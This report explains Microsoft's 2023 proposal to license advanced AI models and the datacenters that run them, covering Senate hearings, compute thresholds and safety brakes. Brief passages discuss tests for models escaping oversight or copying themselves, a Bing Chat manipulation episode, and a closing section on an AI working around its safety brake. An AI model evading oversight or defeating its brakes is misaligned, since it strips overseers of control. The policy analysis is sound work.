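# Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license advanced AI models and the datacenters that run them

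## What did Microsoft propose in 2023, and what prompted it?

In May 2023 Microsoft asked governments to license the most advanced artificial intelligence models and the datacenters that run them. A company would need permission from a new government agency before building or releasing one of these models. Datacenter owners would need a license too, and the companies involved would have to find out who was using the technology, much as a bank has to know its customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, set out the plan on May 25 in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (Smith, 2023; "the Blueprint") and defended it before a US Senate subcommittee that September.

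### Models, datacenters and the layers between

The plan concerns foundation models, which are large AI systems that a developer trains on an enormous body of data and that other people can put to many uses. Smith's usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Engineers used to build a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, and train it on many labeled examples. Smith explains that, with enough computing power, one model could learn from billions of pages of public text and then summarize a speech, moderate a gaming chat or write code.

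He argued that new law was needed because these models are hard to predict. As developers scaled them up, the models gained some abilities that smaller versions had not shown and nobody had forecast. Even after rigorous testing, Microsoft sometimes learned the full extent of what a model could do only after releasing it to a controlled group of users.

Training is the long computation that creates a model. Thousands of chips work together to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it handles its data well. Deployment comes afterwards, when the finished model runs on servers and answers people's requests.

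For GPT-4, these stages happened in different places. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco trained it on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for them west of Des Moines, Iowa. When Microsoft announced the machine in 2020, it had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Microsoft ranked it among the world's five most powerful supercomputers. In his launch speech, released as a podcast with the paper's title, *Governing AI*, Smith complained that everyone was talking about GPT-4 and nobody had asked where it was made.

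Deployment is much more spread out than training. Microsoft runs GPT-4 for users on its cloud service Azure, from datacenters in several countries. That still takes a great many GPUs and a lot of money, but Smith notes that it does not take the same highly specialized machine as training. Regulating deployment would therefore mean watching many sites, rather than the few used for training. Smith is not quite consistent about which he wants to cover. His chart of the proposed rules has a datacenter license for "training and deployment", while a heading three pages later speaks of "testing or deployment". The text around the heading suggests that he meant to cover training, testing and deployment.

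Models and datacenters are two layers of a technology stack, in which each layer depends on the ones below. Smith divides the stack for foundation models into five layers, though he says any two developers would probably draw it differently.

| Layer, from the top | What it is | What Smith proposed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The programs people use, such as ChatGPT, Bing Chat or GitHub Copilot | Existing law, with more AI expertise in the agencies that enforce it |
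| API services | The connection (application program interface) through which a program sends requests to a model and gets answers back | No separate rule |
| Pre-trained models | Foundation models such as GPT-4 | Safety and security requirements before release, then a license to deploy |
| Acceleration software | Tools that speed up the building and running of large models | No separate rule |
| Datacenter infrastructure | Clusters of advanced GPUs with very fast connections between them | A license for the operator |

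For regulation, then, he reduces five layers to three: applications, models and infrastructure. The principle is that the law should place each duty on whoever manages that part of the technology. At the top he mostly wants governments to enforce the laws they have. A bank may not discriminate by race when it decides on mortgages, and it gets no new defense if it hands the decision to software; nobody, he writes, should be able to tell a judge that a machine made them do it. New law comes in lower down, because a model that can serve thousands of purposes has no single use for an existing agency to regulate. (That last step is an inference from his argument, though it seems the natural one.)

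### Spring 2023

Federal officials were already paying attention to AI when the paper came out. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and Alphabet (White House, 2023). According to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*, President Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". McCabe, in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, called the meeting the administration's most visible effort to confront the growing calls for regulation.

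The meeting was about how companies should behave. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), lists three subjects: openness about AI systems, testing them for safety, and securing them against attack. It does not list licensing. Microsoft responded to the meeting in the Blueprint with promises it could keep without any new law. It would follow the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, had finished in January. It would also have experts from outside the product team attack its high-risk systems before release (red teaming) and publish a yearly transparency report.

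The licensing proposal had a more direct forerunner in the Senate. On May 16 the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held what its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, called the first in a series of hearings to write the rules of AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he opened by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. He said Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

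Altman, the main witness, suggested in his opening statement that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina then compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes and that OpenAI had been calling for it. He also agreed that an agency should be able to revoke the license.

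Later Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman offered these:

- a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and can revoke the license;
- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency is the only judge.

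Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii told Altman she could not picture a licensing scheme for anything so vast, and pointed out that a rule about labeling AI-generated images would not need one. Altman conceded the point. He said the license was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with something like the full range of human abilities. Nine days later, Smith described the models that would need a license as closer to the present, using GPT-4 itself to illustrate them.

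The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI companies, also wanted a new agency, along with a safety review before wide release like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency. She argued that existing regulators should oversee rules for particular risky uses, but when Graham asked whether such tools should need a license, she said "some of them, potentially". IBM had therefore publicly argued against the approach before Microsoft adopted it.

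In the Blueprint, Smith refers to Altman's testimony from the week before, endorses his call for licensing, and supports a new regulator to carry it out. The endorsement was hardly independent, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied the computing on which OpenAI built its models. Altman had spoken to Graham and Kennedy about licensing models, and Smith argued that a regulator could enforce such licenses only by also regulating the datacenters that run the models. Altman had come near this idea when he told Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive GPUs gave the United States a means of setting international standards, but in that answer he did not propose licensing the owners of the chips.

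Smith had shown Microsoft's proposals to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was working on his own framework for AI. Smith told the *Washington Post* that Schumer had "pushed him to think harder in some areas", GeekWire reported on the day of the launch. News coverage does not seem to have identified those areas.

Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a Fortune report published the same day, contrasted the Blueprint with a Google policy paper from that month, which did not call for a new agency and instead asked existing regulators to update their rules for AI in their own sectors. Smith quotes that recommendation with approval but applies it only to applications, the top layer of the stack, so the two companies still disagreed about the models and datacenters below.

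### The five points

The policy half of the Blueprint consists of five recommendations. (The other half describes how Microsoft governs its own AI work, for which it then had nearly 350 people.)

1. Governments should build on safety frameworks that already exist, above all NIST's, for instance by buying critical AI systems only from vendors who attest that they follow it.
2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic, should have safety brakes: built-in means of detecting unintended behavior and disengaging the system.
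3. The law should follow the technology stack, with existing law for applications, and new rules and licenses for highly capable models and for the datacenters that host them.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academic researchers and nonprofits should get access to the computing power they could not otherwise afford.
5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the problems that AI brings, such as faked video and foreign influence campaigns.

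Point three proposes the licenses, and point two gives a reason for licensing datacenters that has little to do with who may build a model. An AI system running part of the grid would have to operate in a licensed datacenter, so that the datacenter's operator could step in if the power company's own safety brake failed. Smith illustrates the idea with Elisha Otis, who in 1854 stood on a hoisted platform at the New York World's Fair, cut the cable, and let his new brake stop the fall.

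Smith borrowed the other part of point three from banking, where governments use a principle called "know your customer" (KYC) to fight money laundering and the financing of crime and terrorism. Under KYC, a bank verifies the customer's identity, establishes a risk profile (a judgment of how likely the customer is to misuse the account), and monitors transactions for suspicious activity. When a corner shop opens an account, for example, the bank checks the owner's identity documents, notes that such a shop should take in modest daily sums, and looks again if large transfers from abroad start to arrive. The bank needs a verified identity to know whose risk it is judging, and the risk profile helps it recognize unusual transfers.

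Smith's version for AI is KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer, know your content. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud datacenters on which they build and run them. In sensitive cases, whichever company dealt directly with a customer would have to know that customer, as banks already must. The public should be able to tell, from a label or other mark, when AI has produced a video or a recording.

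Smith writes in the foreword, and again at the start of the policy chapter, that every part of the Blueprint will "require deeper development". He ends the licensing discussion by calling its proposals early ideas, to which OpenAI would soon add its own contributions. The caveat applies most to the licensing plan, which leaves open exactly where to draw the line between highly capable models and ordinary ones, and which company should collect and keep data about customers. Legislators could have used the plan's overall structure, but they would have had to write most of the law themselves.

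On May 25, 2023, Smith published the Blueprint and presented it in Washington. On June 29 he took it to Brussels. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) records that he asked there for licensing of highly capable models to be included in a voluntary code among the G7 group of rich democracies. On September 12 he testified on the Blueprint before Blumenthal's subcommittee. That same month, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, released their own outline for an AI law with licensing.

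## Which AI models would have needed a license, and to do what?

Smith wanted to license only a small class of the most capable AI models. Most AI models still do one job, and Smith (2023) argued in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, that these needed no new law. He told the senators that models like GPT-4 were fairly easy to regulate because there were "1, or 2, or 10" of them.

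### The requirements, in order

For a company planning a successor to GPT-4, the licensing regime would have begun before training did. Smith gave these requirements in the Blueprint, as examples rather than a finished set:

1. The developer notifies the regulator before a large training run.
2. It assesses the model's risks, looking above all for dangerous capabilities and for breakthroughs.
3. Its own experts and outside ones test the model extensively before release.
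4. The developer passes several checkpoints along the way.
5. It controls deployment according to the risk it has found, and according to how well users, regulators and others can manage the risk that remains.
6. After release it keeps monitoring the model, to make sure that the guardrails work and that people stay in control.

In 2023, outside groups were already testing AI models, but only when the developer agreed. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither could. A license would have made such tests a condition of release, but the regulator would have had no standard test to set. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on licensing, described the existing tests for dangerous capabilities as qualitative and custom-made, and called for tests that work the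 same way on every model and rely less on the tester's judgment.

Smith did not explain what would happen at the checkpoints. They could be points where the regulator reviews progress. Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a copy of the model saved partway through training, which can take months. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that the law might require developers to test those copies, which could reveal a dangerous ability while there was still time to stop training.

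The fifth requirement is the vaguest, because Smith named no level of risk at which a developer would have to hold a model back. *Frontier AI Regulation* goes a little further by matching rules to test results. If a model is extremely unlikely to cause severe harm, even after people have improved it, frontier rules would add no restrictions. The paper puts a model in a separate category if testers found nothing severe but remain unsure, because new techniques can make a finished model more dangerous after testing.

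By September the list was worded less firmly. The Blueprint had said that monitoring after release "will be essential", but the testimony said only that it "may also help". Advance notice, risk assessments and checkpoints were now measures that a licensing regime "may require". Smith was by then commenting on the senators' outline, so he may just have been leaving the drafting to them. He reserved "must" for three goals, which had hardly changed since May.

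The first goal is that companies meet defined safety and security objectives when they develop and deploy these models. The second is a steady flow of information between license holders and the regulator, so that both can act quickly on anything that affects safety. If developers reported to the regulator only once, before release, the regulator would miss any abilities discovered afterwards.

The third goal is a basis for cooperation between countries. The Blueprint's reason was misuse. Smith pointed out that moving a model's weights across a border was "currently trivial". In the testimony he added that developers would benefit, because a system judged safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. He compared this to the common standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which let an airplane fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way.

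A new agency would have run the licensing. At the hearing Smith said that it should be independent and should not try to do everything; the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would go on approving drugs and would learn to assess AI for itself. He did not set a term for the license or explain how the agency could refuse or revoke one, although Altman had told senators in May that it should be able to revoke licenses. Microsoft promised to help governments decide which models to cover, what to require and how to enforce it. Accepting that help would carry a risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that an agency with too few experts of its own will know less than the companies it regulates and may end up serving them, and it suggests independent advisers and waiting periods before former regulators can work for the industry.

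### Compute or capabilities?

The agency would first have had to decide which models needed a license. Smith offered two methods. A compute threshold would require a license for models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold would require one for models with abilities that the law named as important for safety and security. Smith thought a compute threshold was workable but already imperfect, and unlikely to last as algorithms improved. He thought a capability threshold would last longer but be "unquestionably more complex". He suggested starting with compute and moving to capabilities "in short order".

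The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities directly would be better, but notes that people often discover them only after training, or even after release. Smith's first requirement, notice before a large training run, needs something like a compute threshold because a developer cannot report in advance a capability nobody expected.

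A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), which later became a common trigger for extra scrutiny, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance to a third each year. If one company trains a model just over the threshold, a second company can match it a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and a third can match it after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25. Only the first company would need a license, although all three models perform equally well.

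A threefold gain each year may be too cautious. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Then they described the relation between capability and computation with a simple equation:

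C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability a developer gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of models. The models in a generation share their data and methods, so most of the difference between them should come from scale. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, log F has to fall by 0.297/0.168 a year, so F shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

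| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3× (the illustration above) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× (their central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50× (top of their range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The range is very wide, mostly because of uncertainty about k. The newest generation, Llama 3.1, gives a gain of 20× a year, which Ho and colleagues themselves distrust; the two older ones give 4× and 5×. Benchmarks also measure general ability, so the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than these estimates. Still, under every estimate except those at the bottom of the range, a fixed threshold stops covering models at a performance level it used to cover. At the central estimate, this happens within months.

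Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. After two years, the biggest runs would use about sixteen times as much computation as the threshold allows without a license, and a threshold that once covered one or two developers would probably cover many more. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep the licensed class small, but lower it to keep covering models as capable as the first one. Smith wanted both a small class and coverage of dangerous capabilities, which a single compute threshold could not provide for long.

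According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or set a fixed threshold of capability. Smith called it one of the critical questions and said that many people were still working on it.

He described a hypothetical academic who builds an open-source model, which other people can freely use. It does only four things well, while GPT-4 might do 10,000, and it needs fewer GPUs and less data. But somebody could use it to create the next virus that spreads around the planet.

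A compute threshold would miss this model. The example is extreme, but a small model can beat a large one at a narrow task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that narrow models, and models tuned for one field, can be more capable in their own areas. It also notes that big improvements have usually taken about ten times more training compute, so the academic's model would be an exception. A capability threshold would catch the academic's model if somebody tested it first. But the agency might have to test many harmless models to find the dangerous one, and Smith wanted to leave the harmless ones alone. He told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one, and that the law should not require one of people who did not need it.

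OpenAI had not settled this question either. Quartz (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that the company's founders wanted to let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits, but that it was unclear which models they meant. The academic would need a license if the threshold is about the most dangerous thing a model can do, but not if it is about general ability.

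Developers can also avoid a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways to do this, from research by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it a little further on selected data), reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use much more computation when the finished model answers questions. The last method adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute is still a useful first screen for finding models that deserve a closer look, which seems about right. Smith proposed the same approach for the early years, but he expected the closer look to replace the screen soon.

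Three years later, regulators had not made that switch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that AI companies use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, while governments use compute as a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a plausible reason, which is that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

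Ossoff asked William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, the same question, and Dally preferred to look at how people use a model. He said an error in a model that chooses a medical procedure could hurt a patient, while an error in one that controls a building's temperature wastes some power. Judging models by their use avoids the measurement problem. It does not help much with Smith's virus, though, because the academic's model has no official use for a regulator to inspect and the person making the virus would not apply for permission.

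### A license to develop or a license to deploy?

Once the agency had settled which models count, it would still have to know what the license allows. In the text of the Blueprint, Smith wrote of a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. In his chart, the developer meets safety and security requirements before release and then gets a license for deployment only. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use would need a license under the text, but perhaps not under the chart.

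Ossoff asked Smith whether the license would be to train a model to a certain level of capability, to sell access to it, or to buy or deploy it. Smith thought it might depend on the situation, but said "mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". For training, a developer might only have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended, so that the authority could follow the work as it might follow the building of a new airliner.

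To clarify what "deploy" meant, Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before anyone could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared this to Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane to United Airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it is safe. In the same way, the government would certify and license a future model, which he called "GPT-12", before its release. Microsoft, as the buyer, would be in United's position.

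Part of the confusion came from the word "deployers", which Smith had borrowed from the senators earlier in the same exchange to mean companies whose applications call on a model. Under the Boeing analogy, these companies are the customers and would not need the license to deploy. Microsoft's own role adds to the confusion, because it also offers GPT-4 to its customers from its own datacenters. If the law simply required a license from "whoever deploys the model", either OpenAI or Microsoft could plausibly have to apply.

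Smith also proposed a broader license at the hearing than in the Blueprint, where he had left applications to existing law. He told Blumenthal that a company should need a license to release a frontier model or one of the highest-risk applications, just as a person needs one to drive. He did not list those applications.

The senators' outline also differed from the Boeing analogy in that it looked more like licensing a company than certifying a product. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how governments could approve frontier AI, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would make licenses conditional on developers maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A developer with good programs could perhaps release several models under one license, whereas Boeing needs the FAA's approval for each new type of plane.

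Aviation is an attractive model in some ways because the duty falls on the manufacturer, who knows the product best, and every buyer can rely on the same certificate. Smith said the government could avoid slowing everything down if it combined industry standards, national regulation and international coordination, as civil aviation has done since the 1940s. Blumenthal agreed that other countries follow the United States on aviation, and mentioned that airlines around the world had waited for American approval of the redesigned 737 MAX. The example is awkward because the FAA had also certified the original 737 MAX, whose crashes made the redesign necessary.

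AI models are also harder to certify than planes, because some of their abilities show up only in use. Smith told the senators about Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which had reached only 20,000 people when a *New York Times* reporter spent two hours trying to break it and got it to urge him to leave his wife. Smith said that Microsoft had not envisioned this use and had fixed the problem by the next day. If that small release counted as a deployment, Microsoft would have needed a license to deploy before it could learn from it, but if it counted as a test, a company could release an unlicensed model to 20,000 people.

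*Frontier AI Regulation* argues from this blurred boundary that a license to deploy may not be enough. Companies often try out their models on paid workers and their own staff long before a wide release. They may never release some models and instead use them internally to develop other products. Thieves can also steal a model before deployment, and a license that applies only at release would not cover the stolen copy. The paper therefore suggests adding a license to develop, with conditions such as protecting the model from theft and assessing its risks before a training run. Aviation has a precedent for this too. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and it flies under special restrictions.

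Dally argued instead that the government should regulate deployment and use. He told Ossoff that most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive and that people could train them in a datacenter anywhere in the world. If American law made it hard to create models, he said, developers would create them elsewhere. Nvidia, his employer, sells chips for training, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Its weakness is that people can also copy a model to a country with no license requirement and deploy it there.

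The choice depends on how much harm a model can do before its release. If it can do very little, Smith's version is sensible and spares developers a permit for every experiment. If a model can do serious damage through theft, or while the company is using it internally, the regulator needs power over training, which a notice that a run has started does not provide. *Frontier AI Regulation* does not claim that the models of 2023 had reached that point. It warns that licensing present-day systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It is therefore more cautious than Smith about licensing models like GPT-4, even though it would give the regulator more power over later ones.

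Smith's version also relies on developers to report their training runs honestly. Rules that governments made later have the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators in three jurisdictions depend on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or find undisclosed runs. The Blueprint planned to check developers' reports through the licensed datacenters, whose operators might have to report any use of computing that looked like a large training run.

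## What would a licensed AI datacenter have had to do?

A datacenter license would have given the regulator a second company to oversee for every highly capable model, and that company would have found it harder to hide. Smith pointed out in the Blueprint that such a model needs huge computing power, specialized chips and difficult engineering, and few datacenters can provide all three. If their operators refuse to work with unlicensed models, a developer has almost nowhere to take its model. Smith therefore called AI datacenters "an effective control point".

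The two licenses would have depended on each other. In Smith's chart of the proposed rules, a model's license covers deployment "for permitted uses in a licensed AI data center". A developer who broke the rules would need an operator willing to break them too, and that operator might lose the license on which the rest of its AI business depended. (Smith did not name a penalty, but the plan would be weak without something like this.)

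Smith compared the license to the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure. He did not explain the comparison, and he left telecommunications out of the September testimony. He probably meant that a phone company carries other people's conversations but still has its own duty to keep the network secure. A cloud operator is in a similar position when it runs another company's model. But Smith also wanted datacenter operators to be able to cut off an AI system whose instructions might black out a city, and phone companies do not normally have a comparable duty to cut off callers.

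According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, William Dally of Nvidia said that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development, because companies in Asia and Europe also make chips that can do the work. He argued that if American firms would not supply a developer, the developer would buy elsewhere, and software engineers would start writing for the rival chips. Dally mainly had export controls in mind, but his argument also applies to Smith's license, which could make enforcement much easier within the United States but do nothing about a model trained and run abroad.

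Open models are a problem too, because anyone can download the weights and run them on unlicensed machines without the developer's knowledge. Smith told Senator Ossoff that Microsoft was trying to build a "safety architecture" into its datacenters, so that open-source models could run there without causing serious harm. This would help with people who choose those datacenters, but somebody who wanted to make a virus with the academic's small model would have a good reason to run it elsewhere. In the September testimony, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the matters Congress still had to consider.

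### Getting a license and keeping it

In May, Smith wrote that an applicant would need technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and potentially in complying with export controls. He did not define safety architecture, but he gave some idea of it at the hearing, when Senator Hawley asked how Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from harming children. Microsoft puts a classifier around the model to recognize dangerous requests, such as how to blow up a school, and uses what Smith called "Meta-Prompts" to keep the chatbot from answering them.

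By September, Smith had changed the entry conditions slightly. He now included checks on customers, which in May he had listed only as a duty for operators that already had a license. He also wanted every applicant to be able to apply a safety brake, which in May had been an entry condition only for datacenters hosting AI systems that control critical infrastructure. He dealt with export controls separately. Taken literally, the September version would have required a datacenter that only trained language models to have a safety brake for power grids before it could open, which he may not have intended.

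The Blueprint lists four continuing duties for license holders:

1. **Protect the models.** The operator defends highly capable models against attackers, and keeps exchanging information about threats with the developer and the regulator. If intruders tried to copy a model's weights, for instance, the developer could check its own systems and the regulator could warn other operators.
2. **Know the customers.** In sensitive cases, the operator finds out who is using the model. It might also have to report computing that looks like a large training run.
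3. **Help enforce export controls.** This includes controls on models as well as on the infrastructure beneath them.
4. **Be able to apply safety brakes.** The operator can intervene when an AI system that runs critical infrastructure goes wrong.

The third duty, checking who the customers are, closes a gap in export controls on chips. Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing that most AI companies rent their computing from cloud providers. Without this check, a buyer that cannot import advanced chips, such as the Chinese army, could rent time on them.

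Smith told the senators that the license could also make some exports easier. He suggested that if the US government had "some qualms" about a country other than China, it might still let Nvidia sell chips there if they went to a trusted company's licensed datacenter, which would run the model securely, check its customers and block certain uses. The government would be relying on the operator to keep those promises for as long as the chips were useful, so it would need some way to inspect a datacenter abroad.

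Smith did not want to reserve licenses for hyperscale companies, which, like Microsoft, run enormous cloud services. A developer or a company that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power company, could build and operate its own datacenter if it met the standards. He also wrote that licensing would ensure that developers had several vendors to choose from, but it is hard to see how. Licenses would show developers which vendors had qualified, but few would qualify if the conditions were expensive. When GeekWire asked about the cost of licensing after the hearing, Smith said that a regime open in effect to only a small number of companies would be "a huge step backwards".

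He gave no minimum size for a licensed datacenter either. A datacenter would need a license if it hosted a highly capable model or an AI system that controlled designated critical infrastructure. A power company with a single room of servers could therefore need a license, while a much larger datacenter running only ordinary AI models would not. That is defensible, since the room of servers could do more damage, but one license would have had to suit very different facilities.

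### Training, testing or deployment?

Smith never settled on one description of the work that would require a license. His chart and his heading worded it differently, and he used several other wordings in the Blueprint and at the hearing.

| Where | Smith's words | Would a datacenter that only trains models need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, chart | "training and deployment" | Probably |
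| Blueprint, heading | "testing or deployment" | Only if it also tests them |
| Blueprint, text above the heading | "developed and deployed" | Probably |
| September testimony | "developed and run" | Probably |
| Spoken answer to Ossoff | "actually deployed" | No |

The narrow wordings would leave out the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI built GPT-4, if it only trained models. Smith had used that site as an example of a control point. Its operator would have had no licensing duty to report a large training run or to protect the weights during training, when a thief could copy a nearly finished model. Smith also told Ossoff that the model license should mostly be a license to deploy. If both licenses began at deployment, the regulator would learn about training only from the developer.

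The broad wordings would cover training sites and many others, since Microsoft ran GPT-4 for its customers in several countries. Reports of large training runs are useful where developers train models, while customer checks and safety brakes are useful mostly where models run for customers. Protecting the weights is useful in both places. A law could have applied each duty only at the stage where it was useful, but Smith described a single license with one set of conditions.

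He almost certainly meant the broad version, in which the license also covers training. He suggested that operators report training runs, and an operator that hosted only finished models would have none to report. Legislators could not have relied on that inference, though, because a company with a training-only datacenter would have had good reason to argue that the heading's narrower wording applied.

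### Safety brakes for critical infrastructure

The safety-brake scheme starts with the government deciding which AI systems need a brake. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has identified 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Most AI in those sectors is harmless, and Smith gave office productivity tools and customer service agents as examples. As a starting point, he suggested concentrating on systems that:

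- make decisions or take actions that affect large networked systems;
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- operate autonomously or semi-autonomously;
- pose a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether physical, economic or environmental.

A power company's billing chatbot would not meet these criteria. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for a human dispatcher probably would not either, because it takes no action itself. An AI system that opens and closes transmission lines on its own would meet all four. In the September testimony, Smith suggested that regulators begin with highly capable systems that met the criteria, and he acknowledged that few AI systems yet had this kind of control. Requiring that a system also be highly capable seems unwise for the grid, where even a fairly simple program could cause a blackout if a company gave it enough authority.

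Once the government had defined the class, developers would have to build the brake into the system's design, with an interface that people can use. The company operating the system would then test it in the setting where it will be used and keep monitoring it. In May Smith wrote that it should be "provable" that humans remain in control at all times. Testing can find failures, and a long run of successful tests makes a failure less likely, but it cannot prove that humans will always be in control. In the same paper, Smith conceded that developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

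Suppose a power company wants an AI system to run the transmission grid for a large region. The developer builds in an application brake, a program that compares each command with fixed limits and hands control to human dispatchers if the commands stop making sense. The power company tests the brake on a simulated grid and keeps holding drills after the system goes live. Finally, the system must be hosted in a licensed datacenter, whose operator has a separate means of stopping it.

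Suppose faulty sensors report overloads that do not exist, and the AI system starts disconnecting substations to protect the lines. If the application brake works, it detects that the system is cutting off far more customers than the limits allow and disengages it. But the brake may rely on the same faulty sensors, in which case the commands look reasonable and it does nothing. The dispatchers then ask the datacenter's operator to intervene, and the operator uses the datacenter brake, either by cutting the connection between the AI system and the grid's controls or by stopping the servers.

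Smith did not say who would decide to use the datacenter brake. The operator can monitor servers and network traffic but not substations, so it would need a call from the power company or its own information about the grid. It would also need a clear rule about when to act, because stopping a healthy system by mistake could cause a blackout too.

The grid would also have to keep running after the AI system was stopped. Smith's model was the elevator brake that Otis demonstrated in 1854, and a stopped elevator car is fairly safe. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance continuously, so somebody has to take over as soon as the AI system disengages. Smith did not explicitly require a fallback. His school bus example fits the grid better, because he noted that the rules require a trained driver as well as an emergency brake. A power company would need dispatchers who could still run the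 grid by hand, perhaps after years of rarely doing it.

A backup also helps much less if the same fault can disable both brakes. If each brake fails in 1 emergency out of 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together in 1 emergency out of 10,000. If half of each brake's failures come from a shared cause, such as one stolen password that opens both systems, they fail together in at least 1 out of 200, or 50 times as often. Smith called the datacenter brake "a second and separate layer", but he also allowed power companies to hold their own datacenter licenses. A power company with its own license might run both brakes with the same staff and passwords. Hosting the system with an outside operator would separate the brakes more, but it would make the grid's safety depend partly on a cloud company.

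In his written testimony, Smith made the datacenter brake a condition of the operator's license. At the hearing he was less definite, telling Ossoff that an AI system running the grid should have safety systems at "one, two, or all three levels", meaning the application, the model and the datacenter.

Dally proposed a simpler safeguard against the same danger. He told Blumenthal that an AI model only takes an input and produces an output, so it cannot cause grievous harm if a person always stands between the output and any action. Under his rule, the AI system would recommend disconnecting a substation and a dispatcher would decide whether to approve it. That might have prevented the blackout in the example, if the dispatcher had enough time and information to question the recommendation. It would also sacrifice much of the speed that a company might want from automation. Smith's brakes,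 by contrast, are meant for systems that people have already allowed to act without approval.

### Could an AI system work around its brake?

Smith anticipated the objection that an AI system more capable than humans, unlike an elevator, might try to defeat its brake, either by overriding it or by predicting how people would respond and working around them. He based his reply on the reassuring results that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reported for GPT-4 and Claude.

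This does not answer the objection, which was about future systems. Tests of GPT-4 could show at most that GPT-4 could not defeat the brake. Smith seems to have recognized the problem, because he went on to call for industry-wide testing and for rules on frontier models that would "get ahead of the future". The brake therefore depends on the model license. If testers found that a new model could defeat human controls, nobody could rely on the brake, and the regulator would have to keep the model away from the grid.

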